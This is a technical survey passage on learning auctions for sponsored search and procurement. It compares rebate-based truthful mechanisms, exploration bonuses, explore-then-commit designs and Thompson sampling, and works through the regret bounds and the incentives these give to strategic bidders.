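Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins's lower bound on welfare regret applies to truthful deterministic auctions and random choices among them. It doesn't cover the rebate scheme, which is not universally truthful. An advertiser who knew its bid would stand would bid below its value, because it pays what it bids. One who knew the platform would lower its bid would bid as much as possible, because the rebate grows with the bid. Truthful bidding is best only for an advertiser who doesn't know which will happen.

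Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins compare deterministic and randomised auctions in the same setting, with two advertisers and no known upper limit on bids, so any improvement comes from randomness alone. The welfare regret of a deterministic auction must grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, while their randomised auction achieves $T^{1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors.

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins prove their $\sqrt{T}$ bound only for welfare, although Feng and colleagues list it as an improvement on Devanur and Kakade's $T^{2/3}$ bound, which concerns revenue. The known revenue guarantee comes from Wilkens and Sivan, who show that the platform keeps, in expectation, at least a share $(1-\mu)^k$ of what the same learning rule would earn if the platform could compute exact payments. With ten advertisers and $\mu = 0.01$, this share is about 90%. Their analysis doesn't show how far revenue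 under exact payments falls short of second-price revenue with known CTRs.

### When click-through rates depend on the user

So far each ad has had a single CTR. In practice, the chance of a click depends on the search query and the user, which platforms describe with a list of numbers called the context. A platform that knows the context can show different ads to different users, but it has much more to learn.

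Abhishek, Jain and Gujar (2020), in *Designing Truthful Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits based Sponsored Search Auctions*, applied the rebate scheme to this problem. The only earlier truthful auction with contexts they knew of, by Gatti and colleagues, separates exploration from the rounds it sells. In their own model, the context $x_t$ has $d$ components, and the CTR of ad $i$ is a weighted sum of them, $\theta_i^\top x_t$, with weights the platform must learn.

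Their first rule, ELinUCB-SB, adapts NewCB. The platform rotates through the ads in batches of rounds, learns only from designated rounds and drops ads that fall behind. In the other rounds it shows the active ad with the highest bid times estimated CTR for the current user. But it decides which ads to drop using the average context, and eventually only one ad remains. If one ad suits half the users and another suits the other half, dropping either loses value on half of all later impressions. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that the regret can grow in proportion to $T$, although the rule did well in their simulations.

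Their second rule, SupLinUCB-S, avoids this by comparing the ads afresh for each user. It screens them in stages, with a finer margin of error at each stage, and explores only when the designated ad is still too uncertain. Its welfare regret is of order

$$k^2\sqrt{dT\log T},$$

compared with $k\sqrt{dT\log T}$ for the same approach without strategic advertisers. They call the extra factor $k$ the price of truthfulness. With ten advertisers the bound is ten times as large, but it still grows only like $\sqrt{T}$. Both rules are monotone for every click sequence, so the rebates make them truthful in the same sense as NewCB, and with payments just as extreme.

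Later work on contextual auctions mostly makes a different trade-off. In *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, Zhang and Luo (2023) aim for low revenue regret and keep the ordinary second-price payment, so their auction is truthful only within each round.

Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026), in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, look for a compromise that needs no rebates. They study the reverse problem, where a platform buys a service from producers with private costs and has to learn how valuable each producer is in each context. Their explore-then-commit auction is exactly truthful and has welfare regret of order $T^{2/3}$, as expected from the ad auctions with separate phases. Their other design, frozen-payment UCB, computes prices from a short exploration phase that bids can't affect, then keeps those prices fixed while the platform continues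 to learn whom to select. This reduces the regret to about $\sqrt{T}$.

Frozen-payment UCB is only approximately truthful, because the platform can select a producer whose cost is slightly above its frozen price. That producer loses money each time it is selected, so it would rather ask for more and avoid selection. If the best choice in each context is clear enough, a producer can gain at most on the order of $T^{3/4}$ from a dishonest bid over $T$ rounds, or $T^{-1/4}$ per round. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 3% of the maximum cost per round. Chen and colleagues also prove that any auction with frozen prices and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ allows a gain of that order.

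In their simulations with three producers and three contexts, they searched for the bids that would have been most profitable in hindsight. Over 50,000 rounds, these bids raised the average welfare regret from 370 to 805, more than the 712 of the exactly truthful auction. Over a million rounds, they made hardly any difference (531 compared with 528), while the regret of the truthful auction reached 5,235. So the compromise looks better for long runs, at least in this small market.

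*Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Patra, Damle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar auction for choosing among providers of large language models. Chen and colleagues question two steps in the paper's proof of truthfulness. One step assumes that bids don't affect the value estimates, but the platform chooses which providers to explore using scores that include the bids. They conclude that the auction may still be approximately truthful, but that the proof doesn't establish exact truthfulness.

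Related work studies participants who misreport features of what they offer rather than a price, as an advertiser could do by misdescribing its ad. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) gives a truthful algorithm for the case without noise, and its authors conjecture that with noisy rewards, every incentive-compatible algorithm has regret that grows linearly in $T$. The algorithm in *COBRA* (2025) is therefore only approximately incentive compatible. None of these later papers improves on the regret bound of SupLinUCB-S for truthful ad auctions with contexts.

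## Exploration bonuses inside the second-price auction

The rebate scheme gets patient advertisers to bid truthfully, but only through occasional payments that few platforms would risk. A simpler way to explore is to keep the ordinary second-price auction and add an exploration bonus to the CTR estimates of ads with little data. The auction remains truthful in each round, and the bonus often raises revenue because raising the runner-up's estimate raises the winner's price. Li, Mahdian and McAfee hoped that a bonus would also stop patient advertisers from overbidding. A bonus can do this, but one that shrinks quickly gives them a reason to underbid.

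### A bonus for ads with few clicks

The rule that Li and colleagues propose covers pages with several slots. For each ad, the platform counts the clicks $c_i$ and adds up the visibilities of the slots where the ad appeared. They call this sum the expected clicks, $e_i$, because it is the number of clicks the ad would have had if everyone who saw it clicked. Ten impressions in a slot that half the users look at count as five. The ratio $\hat\lambda_i = c_i/e_i$ estimates the ad's quality, which with one fully visible slot is simply its CTR. The platform then ranks the ads by

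$$s_i = b_i(\hat\lambda_i + \hat\theta_i), \qquad \hat\theta_i = C\sqrt{\frac{\hat\lambda_i}{e_i}},$$

where the constant $C$ sets the amount of exploration. An advertiser who gets a click pays the score of the next ad down, divided by its own $\hat\lambda_i + \hat\theta_i$. This never exceeds its bid.

Dividing the bonus by the estimate gives $\hat\theta_i/\hat\lambda_i = C/\sqrt{c_i}$, so the rule multiplies each score by $1 + C/\sqrt{c_i}$. With $C = 2$, an ad with 25 clicks gets a 40% boost and an ad with 400 clicks gets a 10% boost.

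Suppose A bids 4 dollars with an estimated CTR of 0.10 and has 400 recorded clicks, while B bids 6 dollars with an estimated CTR of 0.05 and has 25. Without a bonus, A wins and pays 3 dollars per click. With $C = 2$, the scores are 0.44 for A and 0.42 for B, so A still wins but pays 0.42/0.11 = 3.82 dollars per click. With $C = 6$, the scores are 0.52 and 0.66, and B wins the slot even though its ad is probably worth less.

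Li and colleagues describe the bonus as proportional to the variance of the estimate, but the formula is that of a standard deviation. Unlike UCB, the rule also gives no bonus to an ad that has never been clicked, because the bonus is zero when $\hat\lambda_i = 0$. A good ad that gets no clicks early on can therefore still go unshown, just as it could without the bonus.

### The Yahoo simulation

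Li and colleagues tested the rule on a sample of searches from Yahoo's logs. They took the bids, slot visibilities and estimated qualities from the logs, and treated those estimates as the true values. The simulated platform started with a small number of impressions per ad and ran through the sample 5,000 times, updating its own estimates after every search.

Revenue was consistently higher with a bonus than without one. Efficiency, measured as bid times true click probability summed over the ads shown, was higher with $C = 2$ while the platform was still learning. With $C = 6$ the platform explored too much, and efficiency could fall both during learning and at the end.

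Yahoo could show up to twelve ads, so in these runs most ads appeared somewhere on the page, and even a platform that ignored uncertainty kept collecting data on them. When Li and colleagues cut the page to five slots, the bonus made a much larger difference to efficiency. Without it, the platform settled very early on a fixed set of five ads and never tried better ones.

They attribute the extra revenue to the bonus favouring weaker competitors. Ads in lower slots have fewer clicks and so get a larger boost, which raises what the ads above them pay. They compare this to spectrum auctions in which the seller gives minority-owned firms an advantage and earns more because the strong bidders face stiffer competition. They also state a theorem for a single auction: the bonus raises revenue if it leaves the ranking unchanged and ads in higher slots have more past clicks. (The theorem compares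 the lowest-priced outcomes in which no advertiser would prefer another's slot at that slot's price.) The theorem excludes any incentive that comes from learning, and they consider a proof for repeated auctions too difficult.

The simulation leaves out those incentives too, because every advertiser submits the same bid in all 5,000 passes, whatever the value of $C$. It therefore can't show whether a bonus makes advertisers bid more honestly. It may also exaggerate the revenue gain. In Li and colleagues' theory, advertisers bid above value when the platform doesn't explore, and a well-chosen bonus would make them stop. A fair comparison would count both the higher prices from the bonus and the drop in bids.

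Choi and Sayedi let advertisers adjust their bids in a two-stage model with an incumbent and a newcomer. They find that a platform can earn more when it doesn't know the newcomer's CTR than when it does, because the newcomer, and sometimes the incumbent, bids more aggressively. It can also earn less, notably when a strong incumbent outbids a newcomer whose ad is very good. The revenue-maximising auction in their model is a second-price auction that favours the newcomer at first, through a lower reserve price than the platform would set if it knew the newcomer's CTR. As alternatives, they suggest boosting new advertisers' bids or giving them advertising credit. They note that Google gave new advertisers $75 of credit once they had spent $25.

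### The exact index and its substitute

Li and colleagues expected overbidding to disappear under exact Gittins indices, though even those would need a different payment rule. The simulated rule is much cruder than the index and differs from it most where the platform already has a lot of data.

The true value of learning falls roughly as $1/N^2$ in the number of impressions $N$, while the bonus falls as $1/\sqrt N$. Between 100 and 10,000 impressions, the value of learning shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and the bonus by a factor of 10. For the new ad in Hummel and McAfee's simulation, the best first bid was only 4.2% above the honest bid. The rule with $C = 2$ would add twice the uncertainty in that ad's estimate, a boost of about 60%.

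Li and colleagues justify the substitute by its resemblance to UCB, which has close to the lowest possible regret. That is a good argument for exploring this way when bids are honest, but it gives little reason to expect honest bids.

### How a shrinking bonus reverses the incentive

An impression brings the advertiser information, but it also uses up part of the bonus. An extension of the earlier two-round example, which isn't in any of these papers, shows that the lost bonus can outweigh the information gained.

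As before, a click is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the CTR prior and the price are both uniform on $[0,1]$. The platform now adds a bonus $\beta$ to its estimate $m$, both when it ranks the ad and when it sets the price per click. In the last round an honest bid wins whenever $p < m + \beta$, and the advertiser's expected profit is

$$\int_0^{m+\beta} m\left(1 - \frac{p}{m+\beta}\right)dp = \frac{m(m+\beta)}{2}.$$

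Without a bonus this was $m^2/2$. The bonus helps the advertiser twice, since it wins more often and pays less per click.

Let the bonus be 0.3 for an ad that the platform has not yet shown and 0.2 after one impression.

| First round | Estimate | Bonus | Value of the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost | 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.200 |
| Won, with a click | 2/3 | 0.2 | 0.289 |
| Won, without a click | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.089 |

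A click and no click are equally likely, so a win leads to a last round worth 0.189 on average, compared with 0.200 after a loss. The information alone is still worth 1/72, as it was without a bonus. The fall in the bonus costs $0.1/4 = 1/40$. Being shown is therefore worth

$$\frac{1}{72} - \frac{1}{40} = -\frac{1}{90}$$

beyond the immediate profit, and the best first bid is $1 - (1/90)/(1/2) = 44/45$, or 2.2% below value.

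The two effects cancel when the bonus falls by 1/18, or about 0.056. The advertiser overbids if the bonus falls by less than this and underbids if it falls by more. The level of the bonus makes no difference. If it stayed at 0.3 after the impression, the advertiser would overbid by 2.8%, just as it would with no bonus.

With the usual bonuses, the bonus an ad loses from each impression soon outweighs the value of the information gained. A bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ drops by order $N^{-3/2}$ with each impression, while the value of the information falls faster, like $N^{-2}$. For example, after 100,000 rounds, an ad with 100 impressions has a UCB bonus of 0.48, and one more impression lowers it by 0.0024. If half of those 100 impressions brought a click and one round is left, this drop costs the advertiser about fifty times what the information is worth to it. The advertiser therefore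 underbids, though only by about 0.1% of its value, whereas Li and colleagues set out to correct overbidding.

### An auction with upper confidence bounds

Feng and colleagues analysed what UCB does to revenue when bids are honest. Their platform shows each of the $k$ ads once for free and then runs a second-price auction in every round with the estimates

$$\tilde\rho_i = \hat\rho_i + \sqrt{\frac{3\log T}{2N_i}}.$$

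These estimates don't depend on the current round's bids, so the auction is per-round truthful. Li and colleagues' rule is also per-round truthful when there is only one slot.

The revenue bound comes from an argument much like Devanur and Kakade's, except that the margin of error now keeps shrinking. Let $M$ be an upper limit on the second-largest true value per impression. Except in rare cases, a win by ad $i$ loses revenue only because the platform divides by an inflated $\tilde\rho_i$, and the proof by Feng and colleagues bounds this loss by

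$$M\left(1 - \frac{\rho_i}{\tilde\rho_i}\right) \le \frac{2M}{\rho_i}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(2kT)}{2N_i}}.$$

This holds whether or not $i$ was the right ad to show. Adding up the losses as $N_i$ grows gives a revenue regret of at most about

$$M\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\sqrt{24\,T\log(2kT)}}{\rho_i}.$$

Click-through rates must stay fixed across rounds, but advertisers' values can change in any way, even against the platform's interest, because honest advertisers reveal them before the platform picks a winner.

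The $\rho_i$ in the denominator is a serious weakness for advertising. With ten ads that all have a CTR of 2%, the bound exceeds the benchmark auction's entire revenue until about 130 million rounds have been run. In *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, Zhang and Luo removed the factor and proved a revenue regret bound of order $k\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Their platform keeps a weight for every combination of CTRs on a fine grid, draws one combination at random in each round, and shifts weight towards combinations that would have earned more. With ten ads and a million rounds, the grid has about $10^{60}$ combinations, so the method proves that the rate is achievable but isn't usable in practice. They also give more practical algorithms for CTRs that depend on the user, a case that Feng and colleagues had left open.

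Zhang and Luo argue that truthfulness over the whole run isn't a reasonable requirement in that setting, because advertisers can't control which users and queries arrive. But advertisers can still influence which clicks the platform sees, which is the source of the problem. Their bound holds for arbitrary bids, including strategic ones, but it compares the platform's revenue with what a second-price auction would earn from the same bids. If advertisers bid less, the benchmark falls too, so the regret doesn't include the lost revenue.

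No auction can achieve revenue regret of lower order than $\sqrt T$ in the worst case. Feng and colleagues prove this with four ads whose clicks are all worth 1. Two of them have a CTR of 1/2, and the other two have a CTR higher by $1/(16\sqrt T)$. The platform doesn't know which pair is better, and even $T$ rounds of data aren't enough to tell reliably. Since no advertiser pays more than its value, each impression given to the wrong pair loses at least the CTR difference in expected revenue. The regret is therefore at least $\sqrt T/64$ in one of the two cases. The proof assumes only that advertisers don't overbid and that none loses money by taking part, so the bound doesn't depend on truthfulness.

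### Why the platform can earn more than with known click-through rates

When each advertiser's value stays the same throughout the run and one ad is clearly best, the result is very different. Let $\zeta$ be the gap in expected value per impression between the best ad and the next. Feng and colleagues prove that the revenue regret of the same auction is at most

$$-0.05\,\zeta\,T + O(\log(kT)).$$

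The platform thus earns more than it would if it knew every CTR, and the extra revenue grows in proportion to the length of the run.

The money comes from the runner-up's inflated estimate. Suppose two advertisers both value a click at 1 dollar, ad A has a CTR of 0.5 and ad B has 0.4, and the auction runs for a million rounds. The platform always shows the ad with the higher score, and each impression tends to lower that ad's score by shrinking its bonus, so the two scores stay close together. A gets almost all the impressions, so its estimate settles near 0.5. B's estimate stays above 0.4 because the platform stops showing B once its score drops below A's. This happens after roughly 2,000 impressions, when B's bonus is still about 0.1.

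From then on, A competes with a rival that looks almost as good. A pays nearly 1 dollar per click, whereas a platform that knew the CTRs would charge 80 cents. Revenue per impression is close to 50 cents instead of 40. The theorem guarantees a gain of only half a cent per impression in the long run, but this rough calculation suggests that the platform gets nearly the whole 10-cent gap. In the lower-bound example there is no gap, because the two best ads are equally good.

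Showing B 2,000 times reduces welfare by only about 200 dollars in total, while about 100,000 dollars move from A to the platform. A UCB auction with fixed values thus comes close to charging the winner its own bid, even though it is truthful in every round.

A patient advertiser would notice that it can profit by bidding low. If A bids 90 cents throughout, the two scores meet at about 0.45 instead of 0.5. The platform has to show B about 7,000 times before B's score falls that far, so A loses some 5,000 impressions. But A's price drops to about 90 cents, and it makes a profit of nearly 50,000 dollars over the run, compared with almost nothing if it bid honestly. Rashid and colleagues considered the same tactic of losing on purpose.

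Feng and colleagues define revenue as what the auction earns if everyone bids honestly. That assumption is right for short-sighted advertisers, but for patient ones it makes the gain an upper estimate. In this example, the platform still earns about 45 cents per impression after A lowers its bid, which is half of the original gain, and A could profitably bid even lower.

### Exploring first, for patient advertisers

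For advertisers who care about the whole run, Feng and colleagues return to separate phases. The platform shows all ads in turn for free, and after each pass it computes an upper bound $\tilde\rho_i$ and a lower bound $L_i$ for every CTR. It stops when it finds a clear winner, an ad $i^*$ with

$$v_{i^*} L_{i^*} > v_j\,\tilde\rho_j \quad \text{for every other ad } j.$$

In the remaining rounds, the mechanism stops updating its estimates and runs second-price auctions, using the lower bound for the clear winner and the upper bounds for everyone else.

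Both choices raise the price, because the runner-up's score is too high and the platform divides it by an estimate of the winner's CTR that is too low. With a fixed gap, the platform needs only on the order of $\log T$ rounds to find the clear winner, so the margins of error are still substantial when it freezes them. The revenue regret is again negative and proportional to $T$. This does not contradict Devanur and Kakade's $T^{2/3}$ lower bound, which concerns the worst case over values and CTRs.

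With ads A and B from above, the platform stops after about 8,300 impressions of each, when the margin of error is 0.05. A's lower bound and B's upper bound are then both about 0.45, so A pays almost its full value. This happens because the stopping condition is the same as the condition that A's price is just below its value.

The condition uses the advertisers' values, and in the 2023 version of the paper, Feng and colleagues assume that the platform can obtain them through some truthful mechanism. But an advertiser who knows that its report will determine its later price has a reason to misreport its value. If A reported 90 cents, the platform would keep exploring until each ad had about 30,000 free impressions and would then charge A 90 cents per click, so A would get more free clicks and a lower price.

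In the 2024 version, Feng and colleagues remark that the values matter only for deciding when to stop, so the platform can do without them if it fixes the number of exploration rounds in advance, based on the size of the gap. (The number also has to grow with $\log T$, or the margins of error will be too wide.) But the values also determine which ad is the clear winner, and therefore whose CTR the platform replaces with a lower bound.

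An advertiser can exploit this. Suppose the platform gives each ad about 13,000 free impressions, which brings the margin down to 0.04. With honest bids, A is the clear winner, since 0.46 exceeds 0.44, and it pays 0.44/0.46, or 96 cents. If A bids 90 cents, its lower score falls to 0.414, so there is no clear winner. If the platform then uses upper bounds for both ads, A still wins every round, with a score of 0.486, and pays 0.44/0.54, or 81 cents. Giving the lower bound to whichever ad has the highest bid times click frequency doesn't help, because A could then bid 79 cents, which makes B the designated winner, and take the slot at 67 cents.

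Using upper bounds for every advertiser restores truthfulness, and the result is Devanur and Kakade's auction with a shorter exploration phase. But the revenue gain is no longer certain. With equal margins, inflating both CTR estimates raises the price only if the winner has a higher CTR than the runner-up. If the winner has the lower CTR and wins because its clicks are worth more, inflating the estimates lowers the platform's revenue in every round.

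Another repair keeps the gain, although it isn't in the paper. The platform can test each advertiser separately, with that advertiser's own lower bound against its rivals' upper bounds, and show ad $i$ only if

$$b_i > \frac{\max_{j\neq i} b_j\,\tilde\rho_j}{L_i}.$$

At most one ad can pass this test, and its price is the right-hand side, which doesn't depend on its own bid. If no ad passes, the slot stays empty. With frozen estimates and a fixed exploration phase, this auction is truthful for every click sequence. A pays 96 cents if it bids honestly and gets nothing if it bids 90. The platform needs to know in advance roughly how large the gap is, because too little exploration would leave the slot empty in every round.

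Knowledge about values plays a similar role in *Truthful Bandit Mechanisms for Repeated Two-stage Ad Auctions* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which studies platforms with too many ads to run an accurate CTR model on all of them. A first stage that needs less computation picks a shortlist for the auction, so an advertiser's bid can change which rivals it faces. In one example, raising a bid from 1 to 1.50 lowers the advertiser's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, because the best shortlist now includes a stronger rival. No payment rule can make that allocation truthful, and the welfare regret of any truthful mechanism grows in proportion to $T$ in some cases. When regret is measured against a fixed fraction of the best welfare instead, an auction with separate phases has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The paper gets logarithmic regret only when the platform knows something about the values beforehand.

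### Advertisers who are only somewhat patient

Real advertisers probably fall between the two extremes. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling them with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. When values can change arbitrarily, the best revenue regret is of order $\sqrt T$ for $\gamma = 0$, up to logarithms, and $T^{2/3}$ for $\gamma = 1$. They ask whether any mechanism can beat $T^{2/3}$ when $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

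No later work on ad auctions appears to have answered this. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (2023) relaxes the assumption of full rationality in a different way and reaches a welfare regret of order $T^{2/3}$ for CTRs that depend on the user. Chen and colleagues' procurement auctions reach $\sqrt T$ regret with approximate truthfulness, but they have no discounting either. The next step, according to Chen and colleagues, is a payment rule that can use newly collected data without letting a participant's bid influence the data that sets that participant's price.

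A possible route comes from research on other repeated games. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) proposes that the side that learns should wait before it acts on new information. A participant who discounts the future then has little to gain from misbehaving now. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2023) gives the length of the delay for a different problem. To make any later gain worth less than $\varepsilon$ today, it is enough to wait

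$$D = \left\lceil T_\gamma \log\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil \text{ rounds}, \qquad T_\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

If payoffs are at most a dollar per round, $\gamma = 0.99$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of a cent, then $D$ is about 1,150 rounds. In an ad auction, the platform would keep running UCB but base its estimates only on clicks at least $D$ rounds old. Since $D$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, the platform could make $\varepsilon$ very small in a long run without waiting much longer, so a rate near $\sqrt T$ looks plausible for a fixed $\gamma$.

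A proof would still have to account for small lies, because they cost an advertiser very little in a second-price auction. If the price is uniform on $[0,1]$, a click is worth 1 dollar and the estimated CTR is 1/2, overbidding by 9 cents costs the advertiser about a tenth of a cent per round on average. An advertiser who could gain that much in later rounds could therefore misbid by 9%.

The delay would also be long in practice, because each round is a single page view. If a search term has 10,000 auctions a day and an advertiser looks about a month ahead, $T_\gamma$ is 300,000. With the same $\varepsilon$, the platform would have to wait 5.9 million rounds, or more than a year and a half, before using a click.

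## Posterior sampling in the auction

An exploration bonus shrinks with each impression, so advertisers underbid to preserve it. Posterior sampling removes this incentive because it explores without a bonus. A little-tested ad sometimes gets a high random draw, but on average the draw equals the ad's estimated CTR. Advertisers still overbid for information, because an impression is as informative as it is under a bonus.

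### The Thompson sampling second-price auction

Rashid and colleagues describe the auction that their app store runs for its one sponsored slot. The store charges per install, but the rule is the same with clicks. The platform starts every new ad with a Beta prior, which has two parameters, $\alpha^0$ and $\beta^0$. For each page view it then takes four steps:

1. **Draw.** For each ad $i$ with $c_i$ clicks in $N_i$ impressions, it draws $\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha^0 + c_i,\; \beta^0 + N_i - c_i)$.
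2. **Rank.** It shows the ad with the highest score $b_i\theta_i$, if that score reaches the reserve price $r$.
3. **Charge.** If the user clicks, the winner $i^*$ pays $\max\{r,\ \max_{j\neq i^*} b_j\theta_j\}/\theta_{i^*}$.
4. **Update.** It adds the click or non-click to the winner's record and leaves the other records alone.

In the earlier example, A bid 4 dollars with an estimated CTR of 0.10, and B bid 6 dollars with an estimated CTR of 0.05. A won and paid 3 dollars per click. With draws of 0.095 for A and 0.058 for B, the scores are 0.380 and 0.348, so A wins and pays 3.66 dollars per click. On the next page view, the draws might be 0.090 for A and 0.066 for B. B then wins with a score of 0.396 against 0.360 and pays 5.45 dollars per click.

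The prior controls how much the platform explores. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, the click-through rates drawn for a new ad average 5%. After 100 impressions and two clicks, the posterior is Beta(3, 117), and the draws average 2.5%. A more optimistic prior would have brought the ad more impressions over the same period.

Rashid and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that honest bidding is a weakly dominant strategy if the advertiser puts no weight on the future ($\delta = 0$) and the draw doesn't depend on the current bid. The second condition holds because the platform makes the draws before it uses the bids. By the usual second-price argument, honest bidding is then optimal for every set of draws, so the result holds whatever the advertiser's attitude to risk, and even if the advertiser could see the draws before bidding. The result covers a single slot and doesn't extend to the generalised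 second-price auction with several slots, where honest bidding is generally not an equilibrium.

The first condition is the restrictive one, because a patient advertiser also cares how a win changes its later draws. Rashid and colleagues expect the temptation to influence those draws to be greatest early, when beliefs are still close to the prior.

### The two-round example with random draws

The draws make little difference to a patient advertiser, as the earlier two-round example shows. This calculation isn't in Rashid and colleagues' paper. A click is again worth 1, there is no discounting, and the CTR prior and the price are both uniform on $[0,1]$.

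In the last round the advertiser bids honestly. If its estimated CTR is $m$ and the platform draws $\theta$, it wins when $p < \theta$ and expects a profit of

$$\int_0^{\theta} m\left(1 - \frac{p}{\theta}\right)dp = \frac{m\,\theta}{2}.$$

This is linear in the draw, and the draw has mean $m$, so the last round is worth $m^2/2$, as it was without draws. It is still worth 1/8 after a loss and 5/36 on average after a win, so the value of learning is 1/72.

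In the first round, winning at price $p$ with a draw of $\theta$ yields an expected profit of $\tfrac12(1 - p/\theta)$ now and 1/72 later. The sum is positive when $p < \tfrac{37}{36}\theta$, so the best first bid is 37/36 whatever the draw, which is 2.8% above value, as before. An advertiser that privately knows its CTR also bids as it did without draws, 5% above value if the CTR is 0.8 and 5% below if it is 0.2.

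Random draws do help when the price is constant. With a constant price of 0.55 and no draws, an honest advertiser was never tested, and it had to bid more than 10% above its value to get tested. With draws, an honest bid wins the first round 45% of the time, and the best first bid is only 2.7% above value. This exploration costs the platform revenue. When the new ad wins, the platform collects about 37 cents per impression on average, although the rival's score was 55 cents, because dividing that score by a high draw lowers the price per click.

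A general property of posterior sampling explains these results. A click shifts the distribution of draws up and a non-click shifts it down, but the average over both, weighted by how likely the platform believes each to be, is the distribution it started with. Before an impression, anyone who shares the platform's beliefs therefore expects it to leave the next draw unchanged on average.

An advertiser with one round to go gains nothing by letting a rival win so that the platform revises the rival's estimate, because the rival's next draw has the same distribution on average either way. Choi and Sayedi's incumbent did let a rival win for this reason. An impression for the advertiser's own ad does no harm either, although it did with a shrinking bonus. The last-round profit is the expected CTR times an amount that rises with the draw. A click raises both factors and a non-click lowers both,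 so testing the ad can only increase the average of their product. With shared beliefs, then, the advertiser never bids below its value in this two-round setting, whatever the distribution of prices.

### Buying from sellers: TSM-D and TSM-R

Ghalme, Jain and colleagues (2017) built what was, to their knowledge, the first mechanism based on posterior sampling, in *Thompson Sampling Based Mechanisms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*. They study procurement, where the platform buys instead of selling. In each round it buys one job from one of $k$ sellers, such as crowdworkers. Seller $i$ has a private cost $c_i$ and does the job satisfactorily with probability $\mu_i$, which neither side knows. A satisfactory job is worth $M$ to the platform, and the best seller has the highest $M\mu_i - c_i$. The platform pays for the job whether or not it is satisfactory.

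Each seller submits an asking price $b_i$. The platform draws $\theta_i$ from a Beta posterior with a uniform prior and selects the seller with the highest $M\theta_i - b_i$. Two mechanisms share this rule and differ only in what they pay the selected seller $i$, where $j$ is the runner-up on the draws. TSM-R pays

$$p = b_j + M(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

and TSM-D replaces the draws with the observed success rates $\hat\mu$ and adds a margin:

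$$p = b_j + M(\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j) + 2M(e_i + e_j), \qquad e_i = \sqrt{\frac{4\gamma\ln t}{N_i}}, \quad \gamma \ge 1.$$

The letters stand for randomised and deterministic payments. If $M = 50$, the draws are 0.92 and 0.88, and the runner-up asks for 10, TSM-R pays 12. This is the highest price at which the seller would still have been chosen, so TSM-R is a second-price auction in which sellers compete instead of buyers. It is per-round truthful for every set of draws, and an honest seller never loses money on a job.

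If sellers are honest, each seller other than the best gets only on the order of $\log T$ jobs, so welfare regret is $O(\log T)$ when the gaps between sellers are fixed. This bound comes from work on posterior sampling without incentives. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first logarithmic regret bound for posterior sampling, which is of order $\ln T/\Delta + 1/\Delta^3$ for two options whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$.

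TSM-D has weaker guarantees even in theory, because it uses the draws to select sellers but the success rates to set their payments. An honest seller can win on a lucky draw and be paid less than its cost. The margin makes this unlikely. Ghalme and colleagues bound the probability in round $t$ by $2t^{-8\gamma} + 2t^{-2\gamma}$, and they claim that a seller gains by lying with at most the same probability.

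The second claim is wrong, as an example with $M = 50$ and $\gamma = 1$ at round 5,000 shows. Two sellers each have a success rate of 0.9 so far. One has a cost of 10 and has done 4,900 jobs, and the other has a cost of 15 and has done 100. The margin adds about 67 to any payment. If both are honest, the cheaper seller usually wins and receives 82 for a job worth at most 50. But if the more expensive seller asks for a price of zero, it almost always wins, receives 77 and makes a profit of 62. Its payment doesn't depend on its own asking price, so it loses nothing by underasking.

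In the proof, Ghalme and colleagues reuse their argument about honest winners, which bounds the probability of an event with the margins subtracted. But a dishonest seller profits in a different event, one with the margins added, and that event is common. The margin $e_j$ never shrinks to zero, even in a long run, because the runner-up gets only about $\log t$ jobs. The regret bound doesn't include the overpayment, because payments cancel out of welfare.

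Ghalme and colleagues designed both mechanisms mainly to reduce the uncertainty that sellers face under randomised rebates. They prove that, for honest sellers, the variance of a seller's profit per round tends to zero under TSM-D. Under TSM-R, the limit is at most $M^2/6$ if the sellers' reward distributions overlap and at most $\Delta^2/(6\mu_{\min}^2)$ if they don't, where $\Delta$ is now the largest gap in expected reward from the best seller and $\mu_{\min}$ is the lowest possible quality. The $M^2/6$ bound is loose. With $M = 50$, it allows a standard deviation of about 20, but the random draws contribute a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 once the best seller and the runner-up have each done at least 100 jobs.

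They also ran simulations with two sellers of quality 0.87 and 0.90 and $M = 50$, repeating each setting 1,000 times with the same job outcomes. The best seller's profit varied least under TSM-D and slightly more under TSM-R. It varied far more under Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins's UCB mechanism with rebates, which lowered bids with probability 0.2.

Posterior sampling explains little of this difference. The rebates ensure truthfulness over the whole run, whereas TSM-R guarantees it only within each round. A second-price auction with UCB estimates, like the one Feng and colleagues analysed, provides the same per-round guarantee, and its prices are deterministic given the bids and the click record.

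### Sellers who don't know when the run ends

Per-round truthfulness is enough if sellers are short-sighted. Ghalme and colleagues assume that sellers are risk-averse and know neither the number of rounds $T$ nor anything about future events. They argue that such sellers treat the current round as the last.

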